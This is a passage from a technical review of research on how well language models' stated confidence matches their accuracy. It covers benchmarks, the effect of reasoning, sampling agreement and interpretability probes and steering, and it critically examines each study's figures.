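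Methods that used the models' internal probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Xiong and colleagues call the gap narrow, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison. This is partly because neither method did well, and 0.522 is barely better than chance. The result doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who measured calibration.

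### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Confidence Bench*, which appeared in July. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. There are 50 questions of each type:

- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
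- Calculations in which a rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Questions about a particular word in a well-known book.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered all the questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each answer. The table shows 12 of the models and a human volunteer. The last column, calculated here from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each would have got by stating its average accuracy every time.

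| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
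| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. But this is a misleading standard, because a model that is right half the time and honestly states 50% would also do worse, with a score of 0.25. The last column is a fairer comparison, although a model would have to know its accuracy in advance to achieve it. By that standard, only Flash-Lite did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as if they had stated the same number every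 time.

The two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini, have equal Brier scores, but Gemini owes more of its score to getting more answers right. Claude scored 44% below its constant-confidence figure and Gemini 28% below, so Claude's stated confidence was more informative.

Although Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models in the test, its stated confidence had little relation to whether its answers were right. Nearly all the confidence figures it gave were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

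Some features of the benchmark make the scores less certain. When a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals were on the questions about books, because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. A refusal scores 0.1875 on average, which is better than an honest attempt at 50% confidence. The strongest models also guessed correctly on the unknowable questions far more than a quarter of the time, so the answer options must have contained clues.

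The human result comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer's accuracy on the four types averages 66%, but the reported total is 70.5%, so at least one of those figures is wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models.

### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (May 2026) studied 11 somewhat older models. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, they report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting their detailed results by the number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, so the levels are uncertain, but the gap is nine points in both cases.

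The results follow a strong pattern that the average doesn't show. Each cell below gives average stated confidence, then accuracy. The columns run from reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, to logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam.

| Model | Reading (SAT) | Science | True or false | Logic (LSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% / 98% | 83% / 98% | 83% / 86% | 82% / 97% |
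| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% / 99% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 85% | 98% / 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% / 94% | 93% / 98% | 96% / 85% | 100% / 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% / 99% | 92% / 97% | 92% / 84% | 71% / 45% |
| GPT-4o | 79% / 93% | 92% / 97% | 93% / 85% | 86% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 84% | 95% / 91% | 86% / 69% | 89% / 34% |
| Average of all 11 | 82% / 94% | 91% / 96% | 92% / 82% | 84% / 59% |

Average accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%, but average confidence ranged only from 82% to 92%. As a result, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists described the same hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s.

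A model could show this effect without any special tendency to overrate itself on hard questions. If it always stated 85%, it would be 26 points too high on the logic puzzles and 11 points too low on the science questions. Michael and colleagues likewise explain the effect by confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does. A correction worked out on easy questions can therefore widen the gap between confidence and accuracy on hard ones. If users found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was 14 points too low on reading questions and raised all its figures by that amount, its confidence on the logic puzzles would be even further from its accuracy.

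The logic results need some caution. The prompt limited the written reasoning to 100 words, which probably hurt models without built-in reasoning. Michael and colleagues count Claude Sonnet 4 as a reasoning model, but its built-in reasoning appears to have been off, given its 45% result. They also kept only the questions to which every model gave a readable answer, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles.

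LifeEval varies difficulty without changing the task. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the probability of dying at each age, so adding up the probabilities within the range gives the correct confidence for any guess. For a range of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

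Models differed widely in how much their confidence fell as difficulty rose. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of added difficulty, which means its stated confidence hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by only 0.05 points. Some of R1's success may come from memory. An automated judge found strong evidence that the model was using figures from the life tables in 71% of R1's responses and none of Haiku's.

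The models still often gave their confidence in round numbers. In the six models that Michael and colleagues count as chat models, 91% of the confidence figures on LifeEval were multiples of 5, compared with 61% in the reasoning models. For the three models that provided token probabilities, stated confidence was usually somewhat better calibrated than those probabilities, as Tian and colleagues also found. But the written reasoning had often already named the answer, which raises the probability of the answer token whether or not the answer is right.

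Yang, Wu and colleagues (not the team that tested 40 faulty examples) also found that calibration was worse on harder questions. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), they tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on seven benchmarks. Its ECE was about 0.01 on the two benchmarks where its accuracy was 96%, 0.07 at 84% accuracy, between 0.11 and 0.17 at 65 to 69%, and 0.36 on a set of obscure facts where its accuracy was 4%.

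### Small models that almost always state a high figure

In some small models, stated confidence barely varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The model stated confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of its answers, but only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. Cacioli's earlier work found that other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

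Lowering every stated confidence by about 40 points would fix most of the calibration error but leave the AUROC unchanged, and the result would resemble the model that always states 0.7. A measure based on the probabilities of the model's first answer token reached an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the model had useful information that its stated confidence did not convey. A confidence tag from such a model is not a reliable way to pick out doubtful answers.

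### Whether worked examples help

None of these results shows how solved problems in the prompt affect stated confidence. Michael and colleagues call their prompts one-shot, but their example contains only placeholders for the question, answer and probabilities.

Yang and colleagues did test real examples, but they defined confidence in an unusual way. Before the model answers a question, they have it output the probability that it will answer correctly. They then have it answer the question 100 times. Their Brier score is the average of (s − μ)², where s is the stated probability and μ is the share of correct answers.

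In the ten-answer example, suppose a model always states 0.7 and gets seven of ten questions right. Its score is 0 if it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, since 0.7 is then the ideal figure for all of them, but 0.21 if it would always get the same seven right and the same three wrong. One answer per question is not enough to distinguish these cases.

The table shows the scores with no examples and with three examples taken from the same benchmark's training questions. The last column is again calculated from the paper's other figures, and shows the score a model would get if it always stated its average accuracy.

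| Questions | Model | No examples | Three examples | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.0410 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.0413 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.0268 |
| TriviaQA | Olmo 3 7B | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.1910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.1924 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.1579 |

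Examples helped all three models slightly on GSM8K and hurt all three on TriviaQA, where Qwen's loss was ten times its gain on GSM8K. Even with examples, Olmo and Qwen did no better on either set than if they had stated the same well-chosen confidence for every question.

The examples may push the models towards stating high confidence, which would explain both results. This would improve the score on GSM8K, where all three models get more than 93% of the questions right, and worsen it on TriviaQA, where they get 49 to 65% right. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their models also stated confidence before answering, so the results may not carry over to a prompt that asks for it afterwards.

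If a user has questions with known answers, correcting the stated confidence figures afterwards works better than putting a few of those questions in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps each stated figure to the accuracy measured at that level and never reverses the order of two figures. It lowered the TriviaQA scores of all three models by about a third. The correction mainly improves calibration, since it can't rank answers that had the same stated figure. Fitting it took several thousand questions.

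### Examples that carry feedback

Ordinary worked examples show a model what a confidence figure looks like but not how accurate its own figures have been. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that information by having the model play a game of 50 four-option multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. If the model states confidence c, it scores 30 × log₂(4c) points for a right answer and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, it gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187.

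This is a proper scoring rule, so a model can't raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 points per question if it states 70% confidence, 12 if it states 90%, and −14 if it states 99%.

The researchers then put a replay of the game before each new question. For every round, the replay lists the model's choice, its confidence, the correct choice and the score. It also gives the running accuracy and average confidence, with a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The rounds record past confidence rather than solved problems with reasoning, so they are not worked examples in the usual sense. The instruction to think step by step comes after the new question.

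Fang and colleagues tested four models on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), TriviaQA and GSM8K, with and without each part of the method:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| With feedback | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

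The full method lowers the ECE by 58%, which is the paper's main result. The instruction to reason alone accounts for four fifths of that reduction, partly because it makes more answers right. Feedback adds a smaller but consistent improvement, lowering the average ECE of all four models both with and without reasoning. But when the models also reason, feedback lowers the AUROC of three of them. It seems to have lowered confidence in general more than it helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

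The scoring rule itself may matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which adds c − 0.25 points for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They describe it as proper too, but it isn't. A model that is right with probability q has an expected score of (2q − 1) × (c − 0.25), so whenever q is above 0.5, the rule rewards exaggerating confidence to the highest figure allowed. Even so, the average ECE was only 0.011 higher with this rule.

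The model isn't trained on the points, so the useful part of the replay may just be the comparison between its accuracy and its average confidence. None of the reported ablations replaced the replay with one sentence giving those two numbers, which would make the prompt much shorter and might work as well. Ten rounds often worked about as well as 50, which also suggests that most of the record is unnecessary.

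### The number in the example

A confidence figure in a worked example could pull a model's stated confidence towards it, since the model may copy the figure as part of the format. This would resemble anchoring in people, whose estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. The figures may also indicate difficulty. If three examples resemble the new question and all have high confidence, the model could infer that such questions are easy.

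Other patterns in examples do affect models. In Chua and Evans's tests, placing a black square beside the right option in every example changed many answers. But none of the papers discussed here varied only the confidence figure in an example, so they do not show whether that figure anchors the model's stated confidence. Fang and colleagues describe rounds with heavy losses as "salient anchors" that reshape later figures, though they did not test this interpretation.

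The prompt in *Confidence Bench* includes a sample response with a probability of 75 and explains that 25 means a random guess. Flash-Lite's figures were nearly all around 25 or above 80, so the sample response didn't pull them toward 75. The explanation may have pulled some toward 25, but that is also the correct figure for a random guess between four options, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the same prompt for every model.

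A user could test whether the sample confidence value in a prompt acts as an anchor by running the same questions with values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The value should appear in a format sample without a solved problem, because two of the three values would be wrong for that problem. If average stated confidence rises with the sample value while accuracy stays the same, the value is acting as an anchor. Comparing AUROC across the runs would show whether the value also affects how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

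## Confidence after reasoning, and confidence from repeated answers

In tests by Fang and colleagues, telling models to think step by step improved their calibration, but partly because the models got more answers right. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning improves the stated confidence itself.

### Finding the difficulty or arguing it away

Working through a problem can reveal how hard it is. The reasoning may show that a number is missing, produce different results from two methods, or turn up two names that both seem to fit. Confidence stated after reasoning can reflect these signs, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) treats it as a separate quantity from confidence stated beforehand.

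But the same model writes the reasoning and then rates the result. If it settles on an answer early and then writes only supporting steps, it bases its confidence on a one-sided argument. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) call this "hypothesis lock-in". In their account, the first few words commit the model to an answer, and each further step makes that answer harder to change. Confidence then grows as the argument gets longer, while the chance of being right stays the same.

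The experiment is too weak to test the idea. It used 47 trick questions, and the paper reports a calibration error of 0.015 alongside a gap of more than 0.25 between average confidence and accuracy. Both figures can't be right, because the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning can be one-sided. The researchers used token probabilities to measure how strongly three small models favoured an option before reasoning. When Mistral 7B had a strong preference, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer arguments against the other options, and usually kept its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. However, keeping a strong first choice is often sensible, and the researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence.

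### Checking the explanation against the source

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) was apparently the first study to combine worked explanations with calibration. Ye and Durrett tested OPT, an open model from Meta, and three versions of GPT-3 on questions about short texts. Their worked examples put the explanation either before the answer (explain-then-predict) or after it (predict-then-explain). In the second order, the model answers before it writes its own explanation, so only the explanations in the examples can affect its answer.

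Explaining before answering was sometimes better than explaining afterwards and sometimes worse. With text-davinci-002, accuracy on questions about a few invented facts rose from 72.0% to 86.9% when the model explained first, and to 81.1% when it explained afterwards. With the older text-davinci-001, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 56.8% to 41.8% when the model explained first, but rose to 59.4% when it explained afterwards.

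The explanations usually supported the answer but often misstated the source. In one case, the source text lists 24 volumes for the manga *Seito Shokun!* and 64 for another manga. The model wrote that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64. The table shows how common this was with text-davinci-001. The last column gives the share of cases in which the explanation and the answer were both correct or both wrong.

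| Task and order | Right answers | Explanation true to the source | Explanation supports the answer | Truth of explanation matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| Invented facts, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| Paragraphs, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Paragraphs, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% |

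On the invented facts, a false explanation was a much better sign of a wrong answer when the model answered before explaining. This is probably because an answer must be right if its explanation is true and supports it. When the model answered first, its explanation nearly always supported the answer, so the explanation for a wrong answer almost always had to be false. When it explained first, about a third of the explanations did not support the answer, so a wrong answer could follow a true explanation.

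Ye and Durrett used this to catch errors. For the invented facts, a program checked the model's five most likely answers in order and chose the first whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For the longer paragraphs, they measured how many of the explanation's words appeared in the source and combined that measure with the model's token probabilities, using 64 labelled questions to set the weights. The combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the probabilities alone did.

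This kind of confidence comes from checking the model's reasoning against a source, not from asking the model how sure it is, so it requires a source and a reliable way to compare the reasoning with it. Word overlap is a crude method because it can miss errors like the one in the manga example, where writing 64 instead of 24 changes only one word.

### Models with and without built-in reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with that of ordinary models from the same families, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: calibration error, Brier score and AUROC.

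Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, four of the reasoning models gave fewer right answers than their ordinary counterparts but still had better confidence figures:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1 32B | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
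| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The count of 33 may be wrong, because the printed scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical on every dataset. One set was probably copied by mistake, which would affect six of the 36 comparisons.

In the most direct test of the two mechanisms, the researchers then edited the R1 model's reasoning on TriviaQA and had the model state its answer and confidence again.

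| Reasoning given to the model | Calibration error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses its confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

With the alternative answers edited out, the reasoning argued only for the final answer, and calibration error was slightly higher than with no reasoning. On NonambigQA, the error was slightly lower than with no reasoning, but still far higher than with the original reasoning. One-sided reasoning therefore did little for calibration, and most of the benefit came from considering other answers. GPT-4.1 did much of the editing, so it may have changed other content too.

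Worked examples can produce a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of the R1 model's reasoning, including expressions of doubt and lines of thought that it abandoned. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. All three models improved on both factual datasets. This is the clearest evidence so far that worked examples can improve stated confidence. But the examples presumably also contained confidence ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the reasoning.

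### When a reasoning model reasons for longer

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The paper concludes that reasoning models are overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning. This seems to be the opposite of what Yoon and colleagues found, but the overconfidence alone doesn't conflict with their results, because Mei, Zhang and colleagues did not test matching ordinary models.

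The paper compared low, medium and high reasoning effort for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by more. Averaged over all the datasets, deeper reasoning improved calibration, a result left out of the paper's summary.

The strongest evidence for the persuasion mechanism comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But Mei and colleagues don't report the same figure for questions the models always got right. If confidence rose by 10 points on those, it would separate right answers from wrong ones better, and calibration error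 alone can't show that.

They also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model. Asking it neutrally to assess the reasoning made average calibration slightly worse. Asking it to look for flaws helped R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident.

The two studies' results differ mostly because Yoon and colleagues compared long reasoning with short or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared long reasoning with even longer reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. The task also matters, since more steps can solve a physics problem but can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

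Later results mostly fit this explanation:

- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, by Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), had models list every valid solution to a problem, such as all timetables without a clash. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence and better calibration. On such tasks, finding another solution is itself a sign that the list was incomplete.
- On LifeEval, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 0.031 and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.124, with nearly equal accuracy. R1 may have remembered the life tables, though.
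- *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested unanswerable questions about videos. Turning reasoning on made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining them, by 4 to 13 points, but cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement. The model's overconfidence grew with its thinking budget, but it was not rating its own answers, so the paper is often less relevant than it first appears.

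### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without built-in reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with AUROC up to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

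This would also happen if stated confidence were a poor estimate of correctness and the model withheld answers with low figures. To test that, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. This result fits the persuasion mechanism, in which reasoning makes a model readier to stand by its answer whether or not the answer is right. It is not conclusive, because token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer.

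### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to run the same question several times and see how often the answers match. If m of K responses give the most common answer, sampling agreement is m / K. The model doesn't have to assess itself, but it has to generate separate reasoning for each response.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared this with stated confidence in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They used three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. When they took several responses, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. They also tried a combined score, which is the average of that figure and the agreement. The table gives AUROC:

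| Method | Responses | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence with two responses did better than either method alone with eight. With two responses, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so there are many ties, which stated confidence can break. Agreement did worse than stated confidence on average, but on law questions with eight responses, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594.

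Long reasoning may make agreement between repeated answers less informative, because each response already includes a comparison of several answers. Del and colleagues compared many short responses from gpt-oss-20b with fewer long ones, using the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement separated right from wrong answers better with the short responses. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. The results are compatible because the first concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration.

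The same study found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, probably because the reasoning had often already named the answer.

Prompts that ask for more reflection on uncertainty seem to add little. Del and colleagues found that a plain request for an answer and a confidence figure worked about as well as more elaborate instructions, and worked better in mathematics.

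### When eight of ten answers are wrong

Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price. The right answer is $100, but the model could mistakenly add 20% to $80 and get $96. In an invented sample of ten responses, eight give $96 and two give $100. The eight wrong responses state 90% confidence on average. Each response takes 5,000 tokens, and stating the confidence adds 10 more.

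| Method | Confidence in $96 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.90 | 5,010 |
| Agreement, ten responses | 0.80 | 50,000 |
| Combined, ten responses | 0.85 | 50,100 |

Sampling takes ten times as much computation here and lowers confidence in the wrong answer by only 10 points. The responses can run in parallel, so the wait need not be ten times as long. Sampling two responses takes twice as much computation as sampling one. If each has an 80% chance of being $96, there is a 32% chance that they disagree, which would be a useful warning. There is a 64% chance that both give $96, and the combined score would then be 0.95.

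A model that gives a wrong answer with agreement of 0.80 can still be well calibrated, as long as 80% of the answers with that level of agreement are right. But agreement only measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and more samples can't correct a mistake that it usually makes. Here, a single response has a 20% chance of being right, while the most common answer among ten responses has a chance of about 2%, if ties are broken at random.

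Results from real models are also mixed. Mehta found that taking the most common of five answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 78% to 90%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. These scores are suspiciously low for such easy problems, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have cut off some solutions.

Few-shot prompts add another risk, because all the responses share the same examples. A mislabelled example can push every response towards the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like certainty. Changing the examples between runs would help reveal this. For the coat, checking the arithmetic directly takes less work than repeated sampling. A 20% discount on $96 gives $76.80, not $80.

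## Evidence from model internals and from training

Sampling agreement measures certainty by comparing finished answers. With an open model, researchers can also study its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from the activations alone, such as whether the answer is right. It can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether a pattern in the activations affects the output by steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

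Cacioli trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 4B, the small model whose stated confidence barely varied. A probe on the last layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence, so the activations held far more information about correctness than the stated confidence did.

### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had each model answer every question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.80. A separate probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being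 right.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes on Qwen, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The direction that predicts accuracy is therefore almost unrelated to the direction that predicts stated confidence.

How separate they look depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low values, the similarity in the same model rose to 0.26. With a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence. But their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they took the activations before the model had written any reasoning. The result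 is therefore weak evidence about prompts that ask for confidence after the answer.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the stated-confidence direction changed its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 18% with strong negative steering and to 86% with strong positive steering. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered each model's stated confidence towards it. On MATH, this lowered the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

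All the new information in the steered figures comes from the probe, so anyone with the probe could read its estimate directly. Miao and Ungar don't report the AUROC of the steered figures or how well the probe's estimate does by itself. Their experiment is good evidence that this direction controls stated confidence, but it doesn't show that steering is the best way to correct it.

### When the model forms its confidence

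In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when the prompt requests it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B. In their prompt, a newline follows the answer, and then comes a request for a confidence rating that ends in a colon. A model can't use later tokens when it processes an earlier one, so any confidence information at the newline must have formed before the request.

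Three of their experiments point to the newline:

- Steering there changed the stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the newline did nothing.
- Copying the newline's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.
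- Blocking the colon's access to the newline changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence while answering, stores it at the newline and retrieves it later. The 21% appeared only with a very short prompt. With a longer one, blocking access to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the tokens in between instead. They therefore call storage at the newline the main route, not the only one. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, copying activations again pointed to the newline, but the written reasoning also carried confidence information.

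The stored information includes more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the newline's activations explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. However, Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones than the average token probability of its answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

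### Parts of the network that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confident mistakes in two models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with right ones, kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced the set of connections, called a circuit, that carried the change. Disabling fewer than 0.6% of all connections removed 74 to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. The parts with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and late layers.

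Zhao and colleagues also tried other replacements in Qwen2.5 3B to find out whether the circuit responds to the truth. In their example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. A more negative number in the table means a larger shift away from high confidence, averaged over many questions.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|
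| The right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Something unrelated | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount regardless of the replacement. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in the cases they selected, the circuit produces confidence in the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right. Where the right answer raised confidence instead, they found a different circuit, and the ten most important parts of the two circuits did not overlap. So on other questions, these models' confidence may still depend on whether the answer is right.

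Weakening the circuit by steering lowered Qwen's calibration error on a set of search-engine questions from 0.551 to 0.103. The model got only about 20% of these questions right, so stating 20% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.16. The best score with steering was 0.159. Steering therefore lowered the model's stated confidence but made it barely more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted to labelled answers, gave a lower calibration error than steering in all four comparisons.

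### Where the accounts agree and conflict

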